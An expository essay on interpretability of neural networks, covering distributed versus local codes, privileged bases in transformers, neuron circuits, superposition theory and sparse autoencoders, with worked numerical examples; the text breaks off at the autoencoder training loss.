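Smolensky raised this issue in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). We can describe a network by the activations of its units or by how strongly each of its meaningful patterns is present, and a change of coordinates converts one description into the other. The two descriptions are guaranteed to obey the same kind of law only if the network is linear.

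Let u be the list of unit activations, which the network updates to Wu at each step. Let B be the matrix that converts unit activations into pattern strengths, p = Bu. The pattern strengths then update to (BWB⁻¹)p, so each new strength is a weighted sum of the old ones. The distributed network is therefore exactly equivalent to a local network with one unit per concept, and we can use whichever we find easier to read.

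The twin no longer matches the original network once a ReLU is added. For example, if two units represent green as (1, 1) and square as (1, −1), a ReLU leaves green unchanged but turns square into (1, 0).

| Present before | Activations | After the ReLU | Green afterwards | Square afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| square | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | ½ | ½ |
| both | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |

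At the level of concepts, a lone square turns half green, but a square that was already green stays unchanged. A local network with a ReLU on each concept would leave all three cases unchanged. We can still write a correct law for the concepts, but it mixes them in a way that no threshold on separate concepts can reproduce. This is what Feldman meant when he objected that thresholds break the linear algebra.

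In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky argued that units stand for features finer than the concepts people use to describe a task, and that exact predictions require a description at the level of units. Descriptions in terms of concepts can be fairly precise when a person consciously follows a rule, but they are only approximate for intuitive processes. Smolensky compared the relation between unit-level and concept-level descriptions to that between quantum and classical mechanics.

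Smolensky also doubted that a concept has a single pattern. Pylyshyn had suggested in a debate that one could find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". Smolensky worked through this with made-up features. The subtraction leaves "hot liquid" and "burnt odor", but also "brown liquid with curved sides" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain". Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, gives a different result. The resulting vectors are similar enough for the network to process them alike, but they are not identical.

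Interpretability researchers today often find a feature's direction by a similar subtraction, taking the average activation on inputs with some property and subtracting the average on inputs without it. If Smolensky was right, the result averages over many slightly different representations of coffee, so a direction labelled "coffee" is an approximation even when it is useful. This variation with context may explain why adjectives switched off latents for "shovel", although the autoencoder could equally be the cause.

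### Two kinds of axes inside a transformer

In the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, some layers have a privileged basis, but the central channel, called the residual stream, should not. This stream is a long activation vector that the model keeps for each token (a word or part of a word). Components read from the stream and add their results to it. Attention components carry information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one token at a time.

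An MLP multiplies the stream by one matrix to produce a wide hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, and multiplies the result by a second matrix before adding it to the stream. The hidden units are the "neurons" of a language model, and the nonlinear function gives them a privileged basis. The stream's coordinates are not privileged in this way, because every component reads and writes through a matrix, so we could rotate the stream and absorb the rotation into those matrices, as in the linear layer.

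Yet Tim Dettmers had observed that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-coordinate stream. A feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should contribute only about 3% of its size (1/√1280) to any one coordinate. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one outlier over a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

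To avoid relying on a threshold, Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. It equals 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve. A random direction in a space with many dimensions has coordinates that look like draws from a bell curve, and so does a sum of such directions. If the features' directions are unrelated to the axes, the coordinates of an activation vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. At the other extreme, a vector of 100 activations with only one nonzero has a kurtosis of 98. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after the same activations were randomly rotated.

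One obvious possible cause of the outliers was LayerNorm, the standard method transformers use to normalise the stream before reading it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own scale. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The model performed as well as before, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

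Rotating the trained model's weights barely affected its predictions, which is evidence against another possible cause, rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large features in their own coordinates might help. The team then trained two new models with rotations built in. In one, every component read and wrote through the same fixed rotation, so the components shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. In the other, each read or write had its own rotation.

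Both models learned as well as the original, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared along the axes that the components used. In the model with independent rotations, only slight traces of them remained. The outliers seem to arise when many components work along the same axes and reinforce one another's bias toward those axes. The model does not need the outliers to learn well.

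That left the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights in training. Plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. If we rotate the weights, the gradient and the step rotate with them. The widely used Adam optimizer rescales each weight's step by a running record of that weight's own gradients, so the direction it moves in depends on the choice of axes. On its first step, Adam keeps little more than the sign of each gradient. For a gradient of (3, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 2.83), and the step is still proportional to (1, 1). Rotating (1, 1) back to the original axes gives (1.41, 0), which is a different direction from the first step even though only the axes changed.

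Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes the privileged basis but did not claim to have proved it. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, argues that it does by considering what happens when a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. SGD produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, while Adam produces a different one. Caples, who worked on the follow-up, adds that SGD does not push features away from the axes. A network trained with SGD lacks features that line up with them because random starting weights are very unlikely to favour those directions out of so many. Caples guesses that a privileged basis formed under Adam would survive a later switch to SGD. It is still unclear how the gradient statistics Adam tracks for each parameter draw features towards the axes.

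None of this makes the stream's coordinates readable. A few enormous values can raise the kurtosis, so we can't tell from the measurement whether ordinary features also align with the coordinates. It does show that training can cause alignment even when the architecture gives no reason for it, which an argument from architecture alone would miss.

### Neurons against random directions

Experiments can test whether features line up with neurons, and the best-known early answer was that they do not. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated individual units in an image-recognition network, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. People could recognise themes in both sets of images, and the team concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

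They judged the themes by eye, which may have made the test too easy to pass. A trained network tends to give similar images similar activation vectors, so the images that score highest along almost any direction are likely to have something in common.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used labels instead, on images in which people had marked the regions belonging to 1,197 visual concepts. A unit matched a concept if the regions that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the regions marked for that concept. The team then rotated a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early deep network for images, by increasing amounts. The rotated layer kept the same information and could support the same classifications, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell steadily. This is much better evidence than a comparison by eye, and it favours the neurons, at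 least for concepts that people had thought to label.

Results for language models were less encouraging. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most activated single neurons of BERT, an early transformer. A neuron's top sentences from one collection of text often suggested a simple concept, but its top sentences from another collection could suggest a quite different one. Random mixtures of neurons produced the same illusion, so finding a theme in one body of text was no reason to prefer single neurons to random mixtures, or the reverse.

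### Circuits made of neurons

By the mid-2020s, most researchers tracing computations in language models had switched from neurons to the latents of sparse autoencoders as their basic units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this switch was premature. They measured how many neurons it takes to reproduce a behaviour, rather than asking people what a neuron responds to.

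The main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. After "The parents", for instance, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The test covered four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. For each pattern, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each element affected the choice of verb. They kept the set of elements with the largest effects, called a circuit, and set all the others to their average activations.

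They scored circuits on 40 further pairs. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when only the circuit works normally. If the preference is 4 points in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit working, and 0 with everything averaged, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness is the share of the preference that remains when the circuit is set to its average values and everything else works normally, so despite its name it should be close to 0.

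Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its neurons. These coordinates come after the second weight matrix, so the nonlinear function doesn't single out their axes. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the hidden units' privileged basis, which is plausible, but the larger number of units may also have helped. Llama's hidden layers each have 14,336 units, while its residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. Each hidden unit adds a fixed direction to the stream when it is active, so the hidden units work rather like a dictionary with more directions than dimensions.

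Autoencoder latents still did somewhat better than neurons until the team changed how it estimated each element's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over several steps between a sentence and its counterpart (ten here), and its estimates can be noisy. The replacement, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers for each sentence and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with the autoencoders. The team tested the resulting circuits on the original model, so the simplification affected only the choice of neurons. Neuron circuits also needed fewer elements than circuits built from most alternatives when the method used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

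In a second study, Arora and colleagues examined how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. The groups matched those that an earlier study had found in another model by using a learned dictionary.

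The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capital of another state. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting one neuron in layer 23 was usually enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state.

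This is good evidence that particular neurons matter in ways people can describe, but weaker evidence for a local code. The 23 neurons were the readable minority of the 257, and some of them have odd descriptions. One member of the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. Circuits with few neurons can also have many connections. In the verb test, the team needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

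Their case for starting with neurons is partly practical. A learned dictionary takes extra training and reconstructs activations with some error, while neurons are already part of the model. They recommend that anyone proposing a new dictionary method compare it with MLP neurons. That seems right whatever one thinks of local codes, because a dictionary that does no better than the neurons doesn't justify the extra training and error.

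### Making the axes matter

Researchers can also train networks so that the units' axes matter more. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then pruned the model down to the part that the task required. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to interpret.

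Coordinates of the residual stream often corresponded to natural concepts too, which would be surprising in an ordinary transformer. The requirement that most weights be zero may explain this, because it rules out nearly all the rotations that the stream would otherwise allow and so makes its coordinates privileged as well. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere connects each input to one output, but rotating it by 45 degrees makes every entry nonzero.

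Plaut and McClelland had said that the density of a code depends on what training requires of the network. Here training requires sparse connections, and the units become more readable, but Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also reduces the model's capability. In an introduction to the work, they set the goal of a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also report preliminary attempts to use sparse models to explain an existing dense model, whose training put less pressure on its features to align with individual neurons.

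## Interference: when units can be shared and when they cannot

When a layer has more features than dimensions, reading one feature also picks up part of the other active features, and rotating the axes cannot prevent this. Whether a network can tolerate this error, called interference, depends mostly on how many features are active at once. Connectionists worked this out in the 1980s for one kind of shared code.

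### Large zones and few dots

Hinton and colleagues measured the accuracy of coarse coding, in which units have large, overlapping zones, by moving a dot along a straight line and counting how often the set of active units changes. The set changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone, and the line passes through every circular zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. If 1,000 zones of radius 0.05 are scattered over a square with sides of length 1, a line across the square passes through about 100 zones and crosses about 200 boundaries. With a radius of 0.1, it crosses about 400. A local code that divides the square into 1,000 separate cells distinguishes only about 32 positions along the line, the square root of 1,000.

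In a space of k dimensions, the zones that the line meets have their centres in a tube around it, and the tube's cross-section grows as the radius r to the power k − 1. With n zones, the accuracy is therefore proportional to

n × r^(k−1)

Describing a short edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers, so doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes a code for such edges 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. In one dimension the exponent is zero, so larger zones don't improve accuracy.

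The formula assumes that few dots are present. In the square with zones of radius 0.1, one dot turns on about 3% of the units. Twenty dots at random positions turn on about 47%, and a hundred turn on about 96%, which leaves very little to distinguish one arrangement from another. Hinton and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a zone should be about as wide as the gap between dots that are present together. Units that count the dots in their zones can handle a few close neighbours, but not many. If a local code would already have half its units on, larger zones can only make arrangements harder to tell apart.

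The same reasoning applies to things that have no position, such as words. Each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units identify the one item that belongs to all of their sets. This works for one item at a time. When two items are present, the active units' sets may have no member in common, or may share an item that is not present.

### The superposition catastrophe

In 1986 the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg described the general form of this problem, the superposition catastrophe. When several distributed patterns are active at once over the same units, it may be impossible to tell which patterns were combined. In Thorpe's highly distributed code, for example, a green square and a red square together looked like a green cross.

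The problem is hard to avoid in short-term memory, because people can hear two made-up words, such as "blip" and "blap", and repeat both. Bowers pointed out in 2002 that knowing the vocabulary does not help here, because a blend may resemble two familiar words more than any other familiar word, yet two made-up words could have produced the same blend.

Patterns can share units without causing the catastrophe. In the rotated code for "green" and "square", the two patterns add up to (0, 1.41), and projecting the sum onto each feature's direction gives 1 each time. A blend becomes ambiguous when there are too many patterns for the available dimensions, or when units saturate, so that a unit driven by two patterns has the same activity as a unit driven by one.

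The word "interference" also has two older meanings, both about learning. One is the harmful generalization that Hinton and colleagues warned of. The other, "catastrophic interference" or catastrophic forgetting, is the loss of old knowledge when a network learns new material quickly. Both come from changes to shared weights, and both can occur in a network that handles only one item at a time. The superposition catastrophe and interference between features come from what is active on a single input, so they also occur in a network whose weights never change. A local code guards against all four problems, which makes the arguments about them easy to confuse.

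### Networks that recall lists

In 2006 Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut described a network that seemed to escape the superposition catastrophe with a distributed code. It took in a list of letters one at a time, held them as a single pattern over 200 hidden units, then produced them in order. Botvinick and Plaut accepted that blends are ambiguous, but argued that the network had learned a bias towards the sequences most likely given its training, and that this removed enough of the ambiguity to match human recall.

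Such a bias should work against anything new. In 2009 Bowers, Markus Damian and Colin Davis trained a similar network in which each letter was a pattern over several input units, and it nearly always failed on a letter that was not in its training data. Botvinick and Plaut replied with a network trained on 999 of 1,000 possible syllables. It recalled the one left out of training, but nobody had yet checked what kind of code it used.

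Bowers and his co-authors then began recording from hidden units. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014) reports that a network trained to hold several words at once developed units for single letters and single words, and more of them when it had more to hold. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues asked whether networks that cope with new words also use such units.

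Their words each had an opening consonant, a vowel and a closing consonant, with ten options for each part. This gave 1,000 possible words and 30 input units, one per option. The network had 200 hidden units. One version was trained on lists of up to nine words drawn from a vocabulary of 30, and another on lists drawn from a vocabulary of 300. Training stopped when the network could recall six familiar words about half the time, which is roughly human performance. This took 3 million trials with the small vocabulary and 15 million with the large one.

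For comparison, the team trained the same networks on single words, so that no blends arose. They then showed every network all 1,000 words one by one and recorded each hidden unit's activation. In the table, a unit counts as selective if its activation was at least 0.5 higher for every word with a certain letter than for any word without it.

| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Selective hidden units |
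|---|---|---|---|
| one word at a time | 30 | 81% | none |
| one word at a time | 300 | 100% | none |
| lists | 30 | very poor | none |
| lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 14 |

The third row is the most informative because thirty words were enough for the network to handle most new words when it saw them singly, so the small sample cannot be the whole reason for its failure with lists. Bowers and colleagues concluded that the list network had learned to favour known words, much as Botvinick and Plaut had proposed, and that this bias kept it from handling new ones. With 300 words, the bias could no longer help because too many combinations of known words fit the same blend. That network developed units for letters instead, such as one that was almost fully on for words with a "k" and almost off for the rest.

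Five repetitions gave the same result, with an average of 12.4 selective units in the large-vocabulary list networks and none elsewhere. Long training did not explain the selective units. Shrinking the hidden layer to as few as 10 units made the one-word task harder, so the network needed up to 10 million trials, but it still developed no selective units. Sparseness also mattered little, since a word strongly activated 20% of the hidden units in the small-vocabulary list network and 14% in the large-vocabulary one.

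The team also rebuilt the networks from the 2009 exchange. Botvinick and Plaut's syllable network, which had recalled a new syllable, had 18 selective units out of 75. The network that had failed on new letters had none. This is good evidence for a link between selective units and the recall of new items, because other researchers had designed the syllable network and had expected it to use a distributed code.

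### How much the letter units do

To find out whether the selective units mattered, Bowers and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used a looser threshold of 0.1, by which 29 of the 200 units were more active for their letter than for others. Removing just one of these made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words containing that unit's letter and on almost none of the other words.

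Individual units varied widely around this average. Removing one "i" unit with a selectivity of only 0.42 made the network fail on every word containing that letter, while removing another with a selectivity of 0.99 did no harm. Overall, removing a unit with a selectivity of at least 0.5 caused the expected failures 16% of the time, against 33% for less selective units. The units that were easiest to interpret were therefore, if anything, less necessary. Duplicate units may explain some of this, but the network also kept recalling words with an "x" after losing its only "x" unit. The team accepted that the network probably also had a distributed code for that letter.

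The units stand for letters, but the network's task is to recall words, so the code is local for letters and distributed for words, like the middle layer of the 1981 reading model. The network handles new words easily because they reuse the letter units of old ones, the same kind of composition that let PDP networks generalize. The experiments support units for recurring parts much more strongly than a unit for every familiar word.

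Letter units alone cannot represent a list. "Bat, kin" and "kat, bin" contain the same letters, so the network must also track which letters belong together and in what order. The recordings and removals used words presented one at a time, so they do not show how it does this. They also tested only individual units, not other directions in the network's activation space. A network without selective units could still give each letter its own direction, and its blends could then be perfectly readable. Selective units may appear because hidden units saturate, which favors features that line up with the axes, but the experiments did not test this.

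Bowers and colleagues described several other ways to remember a list with distributed codes. A network can store the items in its connection weights and retrieve them one at a time, or it can alternate rapidly between two patterns so that they never blend. Bowers and colleagues objected that these schemes avoid the superposition catastrophe without solving it. That is true, but a brain or network that avoids the problem doesn't need a local code to solve it. They also acknowledged that future networks might hold several new items at once in a distributed code.

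### A small model of sharing

Interpretability researchers came to the same trade-off from the other side. They knew that many units respond to unrelated things, and they wanted to know when a network would gain from such sharing. *Toy Models of Superposition* studied this in a network simple enough to analyse, whose whole computation is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x lists the values of n features. Each value is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads the compressed vector along those same directions. The bias b can be negative, which pushes small false readings below zero, and the ReLU then sets all negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and b to make the output x′ match x, with larger penalties for errors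 on features the researchers marked as more important.

Without the ReLU, the network represents only the m most important features, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are active all the time. But as the features become sparser, it begins to represent more of them than it has dimensions.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with one feature stored as +1 and the other as −1. The compressed value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the readings are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

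| Values | h | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is active. When both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, then neither is active on 90.25% of inputs, exactly one is active on 9.5%, and both are active on 0.25%, so the network makes a mistake on one input in 400.

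The alternative is to give the whole dimension to one feature and always guess the other's average. Sharing gives each feature an average squared error of p²/6, where p is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active. Dropping a feature gives an error of p/3 − p²/4, but only for the dropped feature. These errors determine how important the second feature must be, relative to the first, for sharing to be better.

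| Each feature active | Error per feature if shared | Error on a dropped feature | Relative importance at which sharing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.0004 | 0.016 | between 0.027 and 37.5 |
| 50% of the time | 0.042 | 0.104 | between 0.67 and 1.5 |
| always | 0.167 | 0.083 | never |

This calculation fixes the weights at +1 and −1 and allows no bias in the shared code, so a trained network's boundaries will differ somewhat. The same pattern appears in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. A feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is not represented, and the best arrangement switches abruptly between these outcomes. Shi and colleagues mention another outcome, which Tom McGrath found in a version without biases. When the features are dense and both are important, the two weights can settle at about the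 same positive value, which leaves the features confused with each other.

Recovering the features accurately depends mostly on the ReLU here. Shi and colleagues consider the same pair with features that are either on or off. When each feature is active 5% of the time, the ReLU readout accounts for about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear readout accounts for half, at any level of sparsity, because half of the variation in h always comes from the other feature. A linear probe could therefore give a poor score to a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

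### More features, and features that go together

With more dimensions, the trained networks arranged their features in regular shapes. Three features can share a plane as the corners of a triangle, which gives each two-thirds of a dimension, and five can share it as a pentagon, with two-fifths each. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, with half a dimension each, were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that shapes this regular may be peculiar to such a simple model.

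The triangle shows how much the recovered values depend on the method of reading. If the first two features are active at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives ½, ½ and −1, which the ReLU turns into ½, ½ and 0. This identifies the right features but halves their strength. A slightly more elaborate decoder subtracts the lowest reading from all three and divides by 1.5, which recovers the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0. This decoder works for any input with at most two active features.

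No decoder works for all three. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by assigning the three directions to red, green and blue. Dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) produce the same point in the plane, so a decoder cannot tell them apart.

Real features are seldom independent. When *Toy Models of Superposition* made certain features always appear together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals, the trained networks tended to give them directions at right angles, so they did not interfere. When there was too little room for that, the networks placed them side by side, and with even less room, they merged them into one. Features that never appeared together tended to end up opposite each other, where the ReLU removes the interference.

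These networks were tiny. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active at a time in the main experiment. Narrow models left some features out entirely, even though all the features were alike. As the width grew, the models represented more of them, until at a critical width every feature had a direction. That width grows roughly as

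E × log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features and n the total. For 50 active features out of 10,000 the expression comes to about 265, though the theory leaves a constant factor open. The total number of features appears only inside the logarithm, so the number active at once matters far more. When some features were active more often than others, the frequent ones were the first to get directions.

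### How wide a layer has to be

Other recent work examines what widths are possible in principle, regardless of what training produces. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often merge. One is that a layer's activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. The other is that a linear readout can recover each feature from that sum.

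A linear readout can separate features even when their directions overlap. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Reading along the "cat" direction picks up 0.6 from "happy", but reading along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and (0, 1.25) does the reverse. To limit interference, each feature's readout must have little overlap with the other features' directions. With more features than dimensions, no set of readouts can make all of these overlaps zero.

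Let n be the number of features, m the width of the layer and k the largest number of features active at once. Garg and colleagues required a single linear readout to recover every feature to within a fixed error, for every possible set of k active features. They proved that a width proportional to k² log n is enough, and that the width must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(n/k). For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, but doubling k requires nearly four times the width.

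The k² comes from the worst case. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. If k active features all shift a reading in the same direction, the error can reach k/√m, so keeping the error fixed requires a width m proportional to k². For most sets of active features, however, some overlaps are positive and others negative, and they partly cancel. The error is then closer to √k/√m, and a width proportional to k is enough.

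*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves this second result for random directions. For any particular set of k features, a width proportional to k log n makes every reading accurate with high probability. The table uses the constants in the two proofs to illustrate the difference, assuming 100,000 features, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 99% chance that the randomly drawn directions work.

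| Active features | Width that is enough for every set | Width that is enough for a given set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 1,350 |
| 20 | about 88,000 | about 2,700 |

Smaller widths may also work, since both proofs are conservative. But the first guarantee is nearly useless for a layer of a few thousand units, while a layer of that size could realistically meet the width requirement of the second.

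A decoder from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, does better still. From all the lists of feature values that could have produced the activation vector, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, it recovers every set of k features exactly from a width proportional to k log(n/k). The nearly quadratic width is therefore needed only when the readout must be linear and never fail.

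Adding a ReLU does not remove that limit. Garg and colleagues showed that a bias and an activation function do not greatly increase the number of features a readout can handle if it must work in every case. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the toy model's own decoder with features that are on or off. The decoder can identify the active features for nearly all random inputs when up to about m/log n are active, but for all inputs only when up to about √m are. This is consistent with the large benefit of the ReLU in the one-dimensional example, where the code fails whenever both features are active and does well only because they rarely are.

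These limits matter because the next layer usually reads a feature in one step, with a linear map and a threshold. Several layers together could do something closer to a search. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this, and concludes that a language model could pack features more densely than a one-step readout can recover. It is unknown whether trained models do this. If they do, it would be a problem for the sparse autoencoders that interpreters use, most of which read their latents in one step.

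### Comparing the two accounts

In both the recall experiments and the toy model, sharing depends on how often words or features are active together. Networks that held one word at a time had mixed units, while networks that held long lists from a large vocabulary developed selective ones. In the toy model, features share a dimension when they are rarely active together and get separate dimensions when they often are.

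The agreement is less exact than it looks, because it depends on what we count as an item. In the toy model, the researchers specify the features. In the recall task, the items could be letters. A given letter appears in about 47% of six-word lists, and in the toy calculation, sharing at that frequency helps only between features of similar importance. The letter appears in 10% of single words, where sharing causes little interference. So far this fits the recordings, but 200 hidden units are more than enough for 30 letters, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain why the single-word networks had mixed units. The items could also be letters in particular places in the list. Nine places give 270 such items, which is more than the number of units, and each is active at most 10% of the time. The toy model would then predict shared dimensions rather than selective units in the networks that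 hold lists.

The two accounts also rely on different decoders. The toy model decodes all its features in one step. The recall network produces words one at a time and feeds its hidden activity back at each step, which allows more elaborate decoding. The bias that Botvinick and Plaut described resembles a sparse decoder in that it resolves an ambiguous blend in favor of a familiar kind of input. This gives the wrong answer when the input is of an unfamiliar kind, and the toy model decodes 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.2 and 0 for the same reason.

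Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different standards of success. Bowers and colleagues required their networks to recall words they had never seen, so the networks had to handle rare combinations. The toy model minimises average error, which a combination that occurs once in 400 inputs hardly affects. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July": a model whose inputs usually pair Christmas with December may still need to represent the unusual pairing correctly. Sparse features can share dimensions with little effect on average performance, but the old warning about blends is still a real concern for today's networks if unusual combinations matter.

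### Shared neurons with room to spare

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when its layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, describes how a network's random initial weights can cause this. Its model resembles the toy model but has more neurons than features and is trained with an added penalty on the hidden layer's total activation.

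The penalty makes neurons compete to represent each feature. Training strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens them all by the same amount. Suppose that at each step training adds 10% to a weight and the penalty subtracts 0.02. Weights above 0.2 then grow, and weights below 0.2 shrink. This threshold rises as training continues, until only one neuron still represents the feature, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

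Two features may by chance start with their largest weights on the same neuron. With m neurons, the probability is 1/m for any two features, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, so a layer of 1,000 neurons should have about five such collisions. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. In about half of the collisions the signs are opposite, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features can stay. The number of shared neurons in the experiments followed the predicted trend.

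Widening the layer is a poor remedy for this kind of sharing, because collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, or about 10,000 neurons for a hundred features. The report suggests, only as a proposal, a fix that would need fewer neurons. It is to copy a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature.

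Opposite signs were harmless because the training data never contained two features at once. A reader of the report objected that the effect might shrink or vanish if features sometimes appeared together. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely coincide in practice, but agreed that the point needed testing. So this rival explanation, which does not require a shortage of dimensions, still depends on how often features are active together.

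A neuron may also look polysemantic because the inputs that activate it share a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not checked whether the different inputs that activate a neuron contain the same word form. For example, a neuron that responds to text about riverbanks and savings accounts may be responding only to the word "bank".

To establish superposition, Shi and colleagues argue, researchers have to show that a readout can recover more features than the layer has dimensions.

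## How a sparse dictionary is learned, and whether it is a local code

In a toy model, researchers choose the features and can check whether a readout recovers them. Nobody has a list of a trained language model's features, so researchers have to estimate the features and their directions from activation vectors alone, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea of a sparse dictionary to Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who showed in the 1990s that a few elements from a large learned set can represent a natural image efficiently.

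### One activation vector, step by step

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of latent activations, and the decoder turns that list into x′, an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The vector b_d is roughly a typical activation. The SAE subtracts it at the start and adds it back at the end, so the latents only describe how x differs from it. Each row of Wₑ helps determine how strongly one latent activates, and bₑ sets the thresholds.

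Suppose a layer has two units and its SAE has three latents, with the directions (1, 0) for "cat", (0.6, 0.8) for "happy" and (−0.6, −0.8) for "sad". Let b_d be (0.5, 0.5), let the encoder rows be (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25), and let every entry of bₑ be −0.1. The SAE then processes x = (2.5, 0.5) as follows:

1. Subtracting b_d leaves (2, 0), which is "cat" at strength 2.
2. The three encoder rows give 2, 0 and 0.
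3. Adding bₑ gives 1.9, −0.1 and −0.1, and the ReLU turns these into (1.9, 0, 0).
4. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (2.4, 0.5), which is close to x.

If the input also contains "happy" at strength 1, the latents become (1.9, 0.9, 0). Three latents can share two dimensions here because "happy" and "sad" never occur together.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many activation vectors:

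‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

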